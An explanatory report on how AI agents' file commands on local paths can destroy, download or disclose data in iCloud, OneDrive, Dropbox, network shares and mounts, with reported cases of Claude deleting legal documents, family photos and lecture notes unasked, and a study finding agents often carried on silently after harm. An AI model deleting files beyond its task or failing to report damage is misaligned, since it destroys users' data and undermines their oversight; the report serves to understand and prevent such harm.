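# AI agents and files that are not only local: sync clients, network shares, mounts and links

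## How a local path can lead to another machine

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. The agents covered here can read, change and delete files on a person's own computer, and people use them to write software, sort documents and free up disk space. An agent identifies each file by its path, such as `/home/ana/notes/plan.txt`. The path gives the file's place in the computer's tree of folders, but it may not show which machine holds the data. A folder with an ordinary name like "Documents" may be the local copy of a cloud account, belong to an office file server, or only point to somewhere else on the disk. Deleting a file to tidy up a laptop can therefore remove it from the owner's phone as well, or from a server the whole office uses.

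Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and in 42% of the 207 the harm went beyond the agent's project folder. That share includes harm to system settings and private files on the same computer, so it does not show how often the harm reached another machine. It did in at least one case, in which an agent destroyed documents in iCloud.

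### From the model to the command

A language model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each round of the loop, the model writes a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. A separate program, the harness, parses the request, executes it and adds the output to the text the model receives in the next round. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples of harnesses. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

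Zhong and colleagues describe two sorts of file tools in a harness. Built-in tools do fixed jobs, such as reading, editing or searching a file. The shell tool runs any command line, including `rm` to delete, `mv` to move, or a program the agent has just written. Of the six harnesses they compare, only Cursor has a built-in tool named for deleting files, so agents will usually delete files through the shell.

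An agent's shell command runs with the user's privileges. The operating system checks which account a program belongs to, so the agent's `rm` can delete any file the user could delete. The harness may first ask the user, or have a second model review the action, as Claude Code now does by default in interactive terminal sessions. However, Anthropic's security page for Claude Code warns that an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can". If the user has connected a file server or signed in to a cloud drive, the command can act on those files too, without another password.

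After the command finishes, the harness passes its output back to the model. A successful `rm` normally prints nothing, so the model receives little information beyond the absence of an error. This may partly explain why the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how it reacted.

### The route of a file request

Suppose the tool call contains the command `rm /tmp/foo`. The `rm` program does not operate the disk itself. It makes a system call, a request to the operating system, named `unlink`, and hands over the path. On Linux the request goes to a layer of the system's core called the virtual file system, or VFS. *The FUSE Wire Protocol*, a programmer's notes on how Linux handles files, follows an `unlink` call on this path:

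1. The VFS splits the path into `/`, `tmp` and `foo`.
2. Starting at the root folder `/`, it looks up `tmp`, and then looks up `foo` inside `tmp`.
3. It calls the `unlink` function that belongs to the file system holding `foo`.

The third step determines where the deletion takes place. The VFS leaves the removal to the file system, the software that manages a particular kind of storage. Each file system has its own `unlink` function. The one for ext4, a common Linux format for local disks, changes records on the disk.

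A local path can lead to other storage through a mount, which is the attachment of another storage system at a folder in the tree. A user or administrator can create a mount at any folder. *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) describes how a path lookup that reaches such a folder jumps to the root of the attached system, whose functions handle operations from there on. The attached system might be on a second disk in the same computer or on a server in another country. In either case, `rm` makes the same `unlink` call and, if it succeeds, gets the same result. Opening, reading and writing work the same way. A program needs no special code for remote files, and it will not detect the difference unless its author added a check.

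Windows achieves a similar result for cloud files with a different mechanism. Microsoft's *Build a cloud file sync engine* describes a driver that sits between applications and the program that exchanges data with the cloud service. The driver presents the files as if their contents were on the disk.

### What can lie behind a folder

An ordinary disk folder keeps its files on the computer's own drive, so a deletion there affects only that machine. The loss can still be serious, since the drive may hold the only copy.

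A synced folder is also on the drive, but a background program called a sync client keeps it matched with a cloud account. iCloud Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox all work this way. The agent's command changes the local folder, and the client then copies the change to the account. Apple's *Add your Desktop and Documents files to iCloud Drive* describes a setting that syncs a Mac's own Desktop and Documents folders. The folders keep their names, but all the files in them move to iCloud, including any created later.

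A synced folder may contain placeholders, which are files whose names and sizes appear in the folder while their contents are only in the cloud. Apple calls these files "dataless", and Microsoft calls them "online-only". When a program opens one, the system fetches its contents, which is called hydration. The system can later remove the contents from the disk to free space, leaving the cloud copy in place, as Apple's *Synchronizing the File Provider Extension* explains. This is called dehydration. Recent versions of OneDrive on Windows have this feature on by default, according to Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows*. Many people with placeholders on their disk will therefore never have chosen to have them.

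A network share is a folder on a file server. Computers reach it through a protocol such as SMB, which is usual on Windows, or NFS, which is common on Linux and Unix. The share appears in the directory tree as a mount, or on Windows often as a drive letter such as `Z:`. The files are stored on the server, so deleting one through the share deletes it there.

FUSE is an interface that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. The operating system sends each file operation to that program as a message and waits for a reply. The program can handle the message in any way, and it often calls a remote service. Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* gives the example of sshfs, which shows another computer's files over an encrypted connection.

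A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* notes that links may cross from one file system to another, so a link in a project folder can lead to any of the storage described above. A junction is a Windows link that works only for folders. According to Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions*, it can lead to another local drive but not to a mapped network drive. A junction can still lead to a synced folder, because that folder is on a local drive.

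### One deletion in five folders

A hypothetical home directory contains five folders, each with a file called `report.txt`. Few people would have all five folders, but each is ordinary on its own.

| Command | What the folder is | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `rm drafts/report.txt` | An ordinary disk folder | The file is gone from this disk |
| `rm Documents/report.txt` | A folder synced with iCloud Drive | The file is gone from this disk, the account and the owner's other devices |
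| `rm team/report.txt` | A network share | The file is gone from the server, for everyone who uses it |
| `rm archive/report.txt` | A FUSE mount | A program receives a request to delete the file |
| `rm current/report.txt` | A symbolic link to another folder | The file is gone from that other folder |

The behavior in the second row surprises people as well as agents. In *What happens when I delete files and folders?*, a thread on Dropbox's forum, newtonprints had the same files on two computers, needed space on one of them, and asked whether a folder deleted there would survive in the cloud and on the other machine. A moderator replied that the deletion would reach both. Deleted files can usually be recovered for a limited time. Apple keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days, and Microsoft keeps them for up to 30 days in personal OneDrive accounts and up to 93 in work or school ones. Deleting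 the placeholder for an online-only file frees almost no disk space, but it removes the file from OneDrive online and on all devices. An agent told to free up space could therefore delete the only full copy.

The file in `team` was never on the laptop, and no sync client is involved. Whether anyone can recover it depends on what the server's administrator has set up. In `archive`, the outcome depends on the program behind the mount. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel queues the deletion request, wakes the program, and leaves `rm` waiting until the program replies. If the program is sshfs, it deletes the file from the other computer. Another program might reject the request or move the file to its own trash folder.

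The effect of a command on a link depends on how the command names it. If `current` is a link to a folder, both `rm current` and `rm -r current` remove the link and leave the folder untouched, even though `rm -r` can delete whole trees. But `rm current/report.txt` deletes the real file, because nearly every system call follows a link in the middle of a path, according to the Linux man-pages. If `current` links to a synced `Documents` folder, the file also disappears from the owner's phone. Other tools that work through a folder tree do not by default follow the links to folders that they find along the way, but many have an option to do so, and a script that an agent writes may or may not follow them.

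### Destruction, download and disclosure

An operation on a path has a remote effect when it causes something to happen on another machine or account, or causes a transfer from one. The cases in this report involve three kinds of remote effect, which differ in what a person can do about them afterwards.

Destruction means that a remote copy disappears or loses its contents. Both deleting and overwriting a file can cause this, since a sync client will upload an emptied file just as it would a good one. Among the 207 cases of harm that Zhong and colleagues examined, local and remote together, 44% were harmful writes and 39% were deletions, so somebody who looks only for `rm` would miss the larger group. Recovery depends on backups, old versions and recycle bins, and on noticing the loss before they expire.

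Download means that an operation pulls data onto the computer. Reading one placeholder fetches one file, which is usually what the user wants. Searching the text of every file in a large synced folder can fetch all of them, which takes time, network traffic and disk space that the machine may not have. Programmers ran into this problem well before agents did. In the comments on *Getting Ready for Dataless Files*, a developer's blog post, the developer of Find Any File, a Mac search tool, reports changing it so that searching the whole disk would not download every offline file from a server. Downloads seldom destroy anything themselves, but a full disk or a stalled task can lead an agent to start a destructive clean-up.

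Disclosure means that information reaches a machine or person that should not have it. An agent that saves a password in a scratch file in a synced `Documents` folder has uploaded the password, and if the owner shares that folder, its other members receive the password too. Merely opening a remote path can disclose information, because the computer has to contact the remote machine. Anthropic advises Windows users against letting Claude Code reach paths that may use WebDAV, an old protocol for files on web servers, because this could cause network requests that bypass the permission system. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' count, though their examples suggest that most had causes other than sync or mounts. Leaks are the hardest harm to repair because, although a user can replace a leaked password, other private information can't be taken back once a stranger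 has read it.

According to Microsoft, moving an online-only file out of a OneDrive folder both downloads it to the new location and removes it from OneDrive.

### Why remote files look like local ones

Engineers deliberately made remote files look local so that programs would not need separate code for each kind of storage. A text editor written for disks can use the same set of calls to open files on a server, or on a kind of storage that did not exist when the editor was written. One reader of the blog post on dataless files had kept a whole home directory on a network file system since the first public beta of Mac OS X. For most people, the benefit is simpler. They can start a document on a Mac's desktop and finish it on a phone, as Apple suggests, and a small laptop can list far more files than it has room for.

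Windows marks each placeholder in the file's record. Many applications mistook such marks for symbolic links and failed with errors, so Microsoft made placeholders look like ordinary files by hiding the mark from most programs. A program that reads a placeholder gets the full file, with no change to its code.

*Why iCloud Fails* (Borrill, 2026) argues that treating iCloud Drive as a file system is a category mistake, and names coding agents among the tools that fail on it unpredictably. The paper is a polemic that ends by arguing for its author's own networking technology, so its broader verdict on cloud storage deserves some caution. Its description of the interface is more useful here. The standard `ls` command lists a dataless file like any other, with valid details, and a program can tell the difference only by checking a particular flag.

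File Explorer shows users a blue cloud beside each online-only file. When a program starts a slow download that the user did not ask for, Windows shows a notification that lets the user block the program. An agent that works through the shell sees only the text that its command prints, usually a list of names.

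## Files listed but not on the disk: the iCloud legal documents case

People and agents often reorganize a disk by copying a folder and then deleting the original. This is safe only if the copy includes the files' contents. A copy of a placeholder may contain little more than the file's name. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office tasks, destroyed 110 legal documents by making such copies and then deleting the originals.

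Zhong and colleagues list the case as R22 and cite issue 32637 on Claude Code's public issue tracker as its source. In their one-line entry, they report that Cowork copied zero-byte iCloud stubs with `cp -a`, then ran `rm -rf` on the originals. Both commands are routine; the first copies a whole folder tree and keeps details such as dates and permissions, and the second deletes a whole tree without asking for confirmation.

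The entry doesn't include the user's prompt or any errors the commands printed. It also doesn't show whether Cowork asked before deleting or whether the user got anything back. Elsewhere in the study, Zhong and colleagues call the documents "irreplaceable", which suggests a permanent loss. But documents whose contents were in the account should have been recoverable for Apple's usual 30 days. Perhaps the user looked too late, or the recovery failed.

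People lost files this way before they used AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Apple iCloud Drive bug permanently deletes files without warning* describes users who dragged files out of iCloud Drive on a new Mac before the contents had downloaded. Only the placeholder reached the new location, and the original was lost. In *MacOS bug on client*, Dropbox user alissa914 reported much the same problem on macOS Ventura. An online-only file showed as 0 bytes, and dragging it out of the folder moved the empty placeholder and deleted the original.

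Closing the sync client before deleting files may not stop the deletions from syncing. In *Careful with Dropbox*, a developer describes quitting Dropbox and then using `rm` on its stubs, intending to replace them with full copies from the same computer. In earlier versions of Dropbox, changes made while the program was closed were safe. The command ran suspiciously slowly, and the developer stopped it after about ten seconds, but their other computers had already synced the deletions. The folder was in a special location where macOS itself passes deletions on to the cloud service.

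### Placeholders on a Mac

Before macOS Sonoma (2023), iCloud placeholders were separate files. When iCloud removed the local copy of `MyDocument.extn`, it left a hidden file called `.MyDocument.extn.icloud`, typically under 200 bytes long, according to *Last Week on My Mac* (2023), an article on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company. A script could avoid these placeholders by skipping every name that began with a dot. A program without iCloud support could copy a placeholder without error and still not have the document.

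Sonoma replaced the stubs with dataless files, which keep their ordinary names but have no disk blocks for their contents. macOS marks each one with the flag `SF_DATALESS`. When a program accesses such a file, the system tries to hydrate it, or "materialize" it in Apple's terminology, according to Apple's *bsd/man/man2/chflags.2*, a manual page in the macOS kernel source code.

Apple calls the reverse process eviction. The user can evict a file to save space, and so can macOS if "Optimize Mac Storage" is on. Borrill points out that an agent may read a file in one session and find it dataless in the next, without having touched it in between. The agent therefore can't rely on an earlier check that the contents were on the disk. Since macOS 15, users have been able to pin files so that they stay downloaded. The Eclectic Light Company's *Optimize Storage* also warns of a bug that makes eviction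 permanently remove all the saved versions of a document, which might otherwise have served as a backup.

Folders can be dataless too. According to an Apple technical note quoted in *Getting Ready for Dataless Files*, asking for a file's details can make the system fetch the dataless folders in its path. Even checking whether a file exists may mean waiting for the network.

Whether a program can fetch a dataless file also depends on how the program was started. *getiopolicy_np(3)*, another Apple manual page, describes a setting that allows or forbids fetching. Each process inherits the setting from the process that launched it, and the system default is off. The same `cp` command may therefore fetch a document when one program runs it and fail when another does. *MacOS* (2025), a question on Apple's discussion forum, describes this problem in a background script that tried to read an evicted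 photo. The script stopped with the error "Resource deadlock avoided", which doesn't mention iCloud.

### How the copies could have come out empty

Apple's documentation does not fully explain the legal documents case. *READ(2)*, the manual page for the call that reads a file, lists two errors specific to dataless files. One means the fetch timed out or hit another temporary problem, and the other means the process's setting forbids fetching. The page does not list an empty result as a possible outcome.

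Neither kind of iCloud placeholder was normally zero bytes long. The old stubs contained a little data, and a dataless file is listed at its full size. "Zero-byte" in the entry might refer to the disk space the originals took up, or to the size reported to Cowork. Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine and reached the user's folders through a shared mount, so the files may have appeared differently there than on the Mac.

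A mount of that kind could also have prevented the fetch. In *Backing up dataless files*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple support engineer Elliott tells the maker of a backup program that the low-level file calls are a compatibility layer and "not a full solution". He expects fetching to fail on a read-only volume, on a volume attached to an unrelated machine, or when the cloud provider's software is not working. He says it might also fail for a folder that the program reaches through SMB or "some other 'intermediary'".

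This could have produced 110 empty copies in at least two ways. In the first, `cp` creates each new file but gets an error when it tries to read the original. It leaves the new file empty, prints an error message, continues to the next file, and returns a failure code at the end. A script that runs `rm` without checking this code then deletes the originals. In the second, the mount presents the originals as empty files, so `cp` correctly makes empty copies and reports no error. ProxCause, in *macOS Sequoia 15.5 Finder sync iCloud hydration failures M4 MBP*, complained of iCloud placeholders that would not download or returned 0 KB, so an empty result may occur even without a virtual machine.

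The entry fits both versions. In the first, Cowork had a warning and ignored it. In the second it had none.

### Placeholders on Windows

Windows has had a common system for placeholders since Windows 10 version 1709. Microsoft calls it the cloud files API, and each placeholder takes up about 1 KB on the disk. A file can be in one of three states:

- A placeholder has no contents on the disk, and programs can read it only while the sync service is available.
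- A full file has its contents on the disk because something opened it. Windows may remove them again if it needs the space.
- A pinned full file has its contents on the disk because the user asked for them, and it stays available offline.

Windows also has "recall" attributes for files like these, though an ordinary list of names doesn't show them. `RECALL_ON_DATA_ACCESS` means that some of the file's contents are missing from the disk and reading them will trigger a fetch. `RECALL_ON_OPEN` means that opening the file is enough to trigger one.

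A program and a sync client can each set how much of a file Windows should fetch, and Windows applies the more demanding of the two settings. The default setting, progressive, lets a program start reading before the whole file has arrived. Reading a small part may still cause the rest to download. In an older answer on Microsoft's question site (*cfapi*), Yang, an outside contractor for Microsoft, passed on a comment from the system's developers that no cloud provider had yet used partial fetching.

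Microsoft's documentation says that placeholders hydrate for any program. However, Dang (2026), a moderator on the same site, warned a user who was copying large folders of multi-gigabyte placeholders that copying can be less reliable when Windows has to fetch each file along the way.

Users may not know that their files have been moved to the cloud. Comments in *CloudFiles.ps1*, a script for Microsoft's PowerShell command line, describe a policy that lets an administrator move everyone's Documents folder into OneDrive without any action by the users. PowerShell keeps add-on modules in that folder. If the modules become placeholders and a download stalls, PowerShell fails to load them and gives confusing errors.

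### What to check before deleting the originals

A file's name and size come from the same record, so seeing them in a listing doesn't show that the file's contents are on the disk. A success code from `cp` means that the command ran without an error, and copying an empty file is not an error.

The table below is a hypothetical example, not a record of what Cowork did. In it, an agent has made 110 empty copies and is checking them against the originals.

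| Check | If the originals appear at full size | If the originals appear empty |
|---|---|---|
| Count the files | No warning: 110 and 110 | No warning: 110 and 110 |
| Compare the names | No warning | No warning |
| Compare the sizes | Warning | No warning: 0 and 0 |
| Compare the contents | Warning: they differ, or the original can't be read | No warning: both are empty |
| Compare the contents and reject empty files | Warning | Warning |

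Comparing contents means reading every byte of both files, for example with `cmp`, or computing a checksum of each. Both methods have to read the original, so a dataless file must either download or produce an error. If the script stops at any error or mismatch, the originals survive. The last row covers originals that look empty. An agent should stop in any case if all 110 legal documents in a folder have a size of zero, because legal documents are rarely empty.

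Downloading everything before copying is simpler. odrive, a sync client whose placeholders have a visible `.cloud` ending, requires users to download a placeholder's contents before moving it from one cloud service to another. Hunter describes a similar practice with Cowork in *I Use Google Drive as My Primary File System*. Google Drive on his Mac streams files by default, fetching them only when something opens them. He found that Cowork might miss streamed files or return an error, although his post does not show a failed run. He now marks his working folders "Available offline" and connects only those to Cowork.

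### Documents that exist only in the cloud

Some files never have contents to download. A Google Doc appears in the Drive folder as a `.gdoc` file, which Hunter describes as a shortcut that opens the document in a browser. The text exists only in Google's service. Green Flag Digital's *Claude Cowork Google Drive* likewise reports that Cowork can read ordinary files in a Drive folder but fails on Google's own formats.

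Comparing contents does not protect these documents. An agent could copy a `.gdoc` file to an external disk, confirm that every byte matches, and delete the original from the Drive folder. Google Drive would then move the online document to its trash, where it would stay for a limited time, and the copy on the external disk would contain only a link to it. Anyone who wants to keep the text must first export it to a format such as `.docx`, as Hunter does before he lets Cowork work on it.

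### A search that downloads the archive

When fetching does work, it can cause the opposite problem, because agents often look for a phrase with `grep -r`, which opens every file in a folder tree.

Suppose a user has 40,000 old files in a cloud account, averaging 5 MB each, for a total of 200 GB. The laptop has 50 GB free, and its connection delivers 100 megabits, or 12.5 MB, per second. The agent searches the whole folder for the word "lease".

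- The full download would take 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours.
- The disk would be full after 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes, unless the system evicted files as fast as the search fetched them.
- If the agent needed only the first kilobyte of each file, it would use 40 MB of data. With a provider that fetches whole files, it would still download 200 GB, or 5,000 times as much.

Elliott similarly warns the backup developer that the contents of a cloud account are often too large for the user's disk. He recommends that a program working through files in bulk skip the dataless ones or treat the cloud account as a separate job with its own settings. Files that arrive over several hours also do not show the account as it was at any single moment, because other devices may be changing it during that time.

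If the search runs in a process that isn't allowed to fetch dataless files, it will finish quickly but miss every match in them. `grep` would normally print an error for each dataless file, but agents often suppress errors to keep the output short. An agent could then conclude that a file it never read doesn't mention the lease.

According to Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, Anthropic's servers process any local files that Claude opens through the desktop app in Cowork's cloud sessions. A single task can therefore download a document from iCloud and upload it to Anthropic's servers.

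### Is iCloud Drive a file system?

Borrill argues that failures like these share a cause. He says a file system should provide stable paths, operations that either happen completely or not at all, locks that stop programs from interfering with each other, and up-to-date listings of files that are present and readable. iCloud Drive can break each of these expectations, he says, because it has to reconcile changes from several devices, any of which may be offline. The history of a shared folder branches whenever two devices change it separately, but a folder on one Mac can show only one current state, so it hides the branches.

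His explanation of dataless files largely agrees with Apple's manuals, but some of his other technical claims do not hold up as well:

- He writes that only the flag distinguishes a dataless file from a real one. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023) obtains a file's download status from a separate property that macOS offers to programs.
- He writes that reading a dataless file may return stale data. Apple's manual page for reading lists only errors.
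- He writes that when two devices change the same file, iCloud keeps the version with the later timestamp. In a 2011 Apple talk, which Nonstrict has transcribed, the speaker explains that an app can be left with several conflicting versions to resolve. The talk is old, but Borrill himself also describes iCloud keeping both versions under numbered names.

Borrill's main case is a folder called "iCloud Drive (Archive)", which held 366 GB and no longer matched his 405 GB live drive. He found 89 folders that existed only in the archive and 57 that existed in both places with different contents. Sorting them out took weeks and custom scripts that compared checksums. Borrill concludes that iCloud had silently removed the files missing from the live drive. However, "iCloud Drive (Archive)" is the name macOS gives to the folder of local copies it leaves when a user signs out of iCloud and chooses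 to keep the files. That folder stops syncing, so every later deletion or edit in the live drive would add to the differences. The case is good evidence that cloud storage can leave someone with mismatched copies that can be sorted out only by comparing their contents, but weaker evidence that iCloud lost anything.

In another incident, which bears more directly on agents, he created a Git repository, a folder with a record of every change to a project, inside iCloud Drive. Within seconds he could not delete any of its 24 internal files, and he blames iCloud's sync program for taking control of them. But the error messages he quotes are worded like those of Linux's `rm`, not the Mac's, and he finally deleted the folder from "the host Mac". This suggests that the failed commands ran in a Linux virtual machine, in which case the shared mount, rather than iCloud, may have blocked the deletions.

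Borrill promotes Open Atomic Ethernet as the basis for a remedy. It is a design for network links in which the sender treats data as delivered only after the receiver has reflected it back. He says formal proofs and measurements are still in progress. A better link might reduce conflicts between devices, but it would not have made Cowork check its copies before it ran `rm -rf`.

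## Deletions that spread through sync: the family photos and the lecture notes

The legal documents were lost because Cowork relied on bad copies. In two other cases from 2026, Claude deleted files its user had not asked it to delete, and the user recovered them from a cloud service.

### The family photos

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. He described what happened on X. According to *AI apologizes for deleting family photos*, aggregoctt's repost of a news article, Claude asked for "permission to delete temp office files", and Davidov agreed. Programs such as Word create these temporary files while a document is open.

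Claude then deleted a folder of family photos. Futurism quotes Claude's admission that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder", which was really the existing `photos` folder. Davidov said it held every picture his wife had taken with her camera in 15 years, including those of their children, friends' weddings and travel. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at over 15,000.

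NDTV reports that Claude deleted the wrong folder while cleaning up temporary files, but Claude wrote that the mistake happened "while reorganizing the photos". If Claude's account is right, the deletion happened in a different part of the job, and Davidov's permission did not cover it.

Capitalization could explain how a full folder was mistaken for an empty one. Macs normally treat `Photos` and `photos` as the same name, while Linux treats them as two, so a script that expects two folders may be working on only one on a Mac. This is only a guess, and a script that never checked the folder's contents would have done the same damage. In either case, the choice of command mattered, because `rmdir` removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error, while `rm -rf` deletes whatever is there.

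Davidov could not find the photos in the Trash because, he wrote, "it was done via terminal". They were not in iCloud either. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that iCloud had already synced the new folder structure, and that he had no backup from Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program. He called Apple support, which directed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to recover the photos.

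The AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page dates the case to 7 February and describes the deletion as alleged. The public evidence is Davidov's own posts and screenshots, and the explanation of the cause came from Claude.

### The lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. He wrote on X that Claude "deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus". The Polish magazine PC Format reproduced his post in *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026).

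Sina's Chinese news report *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives more of the message Baude found on his return. Claude had deleted a file called "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus .doc" and all the notes in the folder's top level that were named "Class N 2023", where N is presumably the class number. It had hardly begun the actual task, having found one wrong page reference but not corrected it. According to the Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), the reference involved pages 484 and 485.

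Claude reported the deletion before Baude noticed it. It had not yet tried to repair the damage, and it asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. In PC Format's translation, Claude writes that the files cannot be restored. In Sina's version, it writes that they have not yet been restored, which fits better with its question about Dropbox. Baude recovered all the files from Dropbox.

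The recovery took two days at most. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported by 6 November that Baude had his files back. Baude's post places the deletion on the previous day. Al Watan dates the post to 5 November and Sina to 6 November, which may only reflect the time difference between Chicago and China.

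The reason Claude deleted anything is less clear. Updating page numbers doesn't require deleting files, and Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface is public. Scripts often convert old `.doc` files to another format before reading them, so Claude may have deleted the originals by mistake while clearing away its own working copies. Nothing in the published messages confirms this.

Baude probably kept the notes in a synced Dropbox folder, but the evidence is indirect. Dropbox had copies of all the deleted files, including a syllabus he was using that term, so the copies probably didn't come from a single upload of old notes. Claude also mentioned Dropbox without being asked, which would make sense if the name appeared in the files' path. However, Dropbox might have been backing up the folder without syncing it, or Claude might have been working in the Dropbox account through a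 direct connection.

### How a deletion reaches the other devices

A sync client passes changes in both directions, from the folder to the account and from the account to the folder. Ask Leo's *Deleted Files Are Removed Everywhere*, an independent guide to OneDrive, follows one file on two computers that are signed in to the same account. When someone deletes `example.docx` on computer A, four things happen:

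1. The client on A detects that the file has gone from the OneDrive folder.
2. It deletes the file from the account, where OneDrive moves it to an online recycle bin.
3. The client on B detects that the file has gone from the account.
4. It deletes the copy on B.

The guide describes deleting a file as "a way of changing it". New files and edits spread through the same steps as deletions, with an upload in the second and a download in the fourth.

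Deletions can sync much faster than the original uploads because the client doesn't have to send the files' contents. Suppose a folder holds 15,000 photos of 5 MB each, or 75 GB, and the connection uploads 2.5 MB per second. The first upload takes 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours. If the client needs 1 KB to report each deletion, it sends 15 MB, which takes six seconds. The service needs some time to process the reports, but an owner who leaves for lunch will probably return too late to stop the deletions.

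A device that is switched off or asleep during the deletion keeps its copy of the file until it reconnects. If computer B was asleep, its client will delete the file from B's OneDrive folder once B is back online. The owner can save the file by keeping B off the network until they have copied the file to a folder outside OneDrive.

### Why the client does not stop a mistaken deletion

The client keeps a record of which files were in the folder and compares it with what is there now. It has to treat a missing file as a deliberate deletion, even though the file could be missing by mistake. Otherwise it would download the file again, and nobody could remove anything from a synced folder.

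The client also can't easily distinguish an agent's deletion from the user's, because both happen under the same user account. Some systems can report which program made a change, but for an agent that may be `rm` or a scripting language such as Python, and people use those too.

Even a reliable label for agents would not show the client which deletions to block, because people often ask agents to delete files. Davidov had approved a deletion, but only of temporary Office files. To block the wrong deletion, the client would have needed that information, which was in his conversation with Claude.

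OneDrive's warning that "Deleted files are removed everywhere" is too broad, according to the guide, because OneDrive only affects its own folder and the account linked to it. A copy of the document elsewhere on the disk is not deleted.

Users may be wrong about which folders are outside OneDrive, though. OneDrive's Backup feature moves the Documents folder into the OneDrive folder, and can also move Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. The guide warns that Windows 11 pushes people to turn Backup on and that they may not remember doing so. One reader found it on after a fresh Windows installation and was sure they had not chosen it.

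### The desktop trash and the provider's bin

The Trash on a Mac and the Recycle Bin on Windows hold files that people delete through the desktop interface. When someone deletes a photo in Finder, the Mac's file manager, Finder moves it to the Trash, and it stays on the disk until someone empties the Trash.

`rm` removes a file's name from its folder instead of moving the file to the trash, and the system can then reuse the disk space. The command is older than the desktop trash, and scripts rely on it to free space immediately. To let the user recover the file, an agent has to move it to the trash itself or use a tool that does.

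The client reports that a file has gone, and the service moves its own copy to the provider's bin, whether the user dragged the file to the Trash or an agent ran `rm`. This is why Apple still had Davidov's photos even though they weren't in his Mac's Trash. He couldn't see them in iCloud because the normal view leaves out deleted files, which are listed separately.

A provider can only keep what it has received. If an agent creates a file and deletes it a few seconds later, the client may never have uploaded it. The client also doesn't upload anything outside the synced folder.

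### OneDrive's change of August 2026

When users deleted a file on one computer, OneDrive used to move the copy on their second computer to that computer's own Recycle Bin or Trash, which gave them another chance to find it. The University of Waterloo's *Files deleted from OneDrive cloud will no longer appear* (2026), a notice to staff and students, announced the end of this practice in August.

Under the new rule, when a user deletes a file on the web or on another device, OneDrive removes any downloaded copy directly from the local disk. The user can recover it only from the web recycle bin, for up to 93 days. The notice says that this makes syncing faster for people with many files and leaves a single place to look for a lost one. The rule does not affect placeholders, and files that a person deletes on the computer itself still go to its Recycle Bin.

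This change leaves one fewer copy to recover when an agent deletes a file from the command line. Suppose an agent deletes a report on a desktop PC, and the owner's laptop also has the report on its disk. The command skips the desktop's Recycle Bin, so the only remaining copy is now in the web bin. Before August, the laptop's Recycle Bin would also have received a copy, which could have stayed there after the web bin discarded its own.

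### When the provider's copy is no help

The provider keeps its copy of a deleted file for a limited time. Personal OneDrive accounts and iCloud Drive keep it for at most 30 days, compared with the 93 days in the Waterloo notice. Dropbox's period depends on the user's plan.

Davidov and Baude both had plenty of time because Claude told them what it had done. Zhong and colleagues found that agents more often carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. A family may not open a folder of old photos for months, so without Claude's message, the 30 days could easily have passed before anyone noticed the photos were gone.

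The bin does not help recover overwritten files. If Claude had saved the wrong text into each of Baude's notes, the files would still have been in their folder and the bin would have been empty. To recover the original text, he would have needed version history, in which a provider keeps earlier versions of a file.

Somebody may also empty the bin. Anyone signed in to a personal account can usually do this, and so can an agent with access to the account through a browser or a direct connection. Cross writes that Claude couldn't access Dropbox's history. But according to Sina, Claude offered to attempt the recovery itself, so it may have had some access to the account, though the offer doesn't show that the attempt would have worked. An agent with enough access to restore files from a bin may also have enough to delete them permanently.

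### Sync compared with backup

Sync arguably made the photo case worse, because it removed the photos from iCloud's current files as well as from the Mac. But it arguably also saved them. Whether sync helped or hurt depends on what it is compared with. In the table below, an agent deletes a folder from a computer, and the owner notices either two days or 45 days later.

| Where else the folder was | Noticed after 2 days | Noticed after 45 days |
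|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Probably lost | Probably lost |
| On a second computer, copied by hand | Safe on the second computer | Safe on the second computer |
| On a second computer, synced through an account that keeps deleted files for 30 days | Recoverable from the account | Probably lost |
| On a backup disk that keeps old copies for a year | Recoverable, except for changes since the last backup | The same |

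Davidov had no Time Machine backup, and NDTV reports that standard recovery tools failed. Sync helped him, because without iCloud he would have been in the first row. But someone who had full copies on two computers and noticed the loss after 45 days would have been better off if the computers had never been connected.

A backup program also copies files to another place, but it keeps the older copies when the originals change or disappear. Ask Leo's guide describes OneDrive as a form of backup against some problems, such as a computer that suddenly dies, but recommends a complete backup as well.

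One reader of the guide, Ernie, has an arrangement somewhere between the two. Every Sunday he runs a script that copies changed files from his OneDrive folder to a folder that syncs with MEGA, another cloud service. If the script only copies, deletions in OneDrive won't reach MEGA, but damaged files will, because they count as changed. He has until Sunday to notice the damage. Ernie says this is not a true backup.

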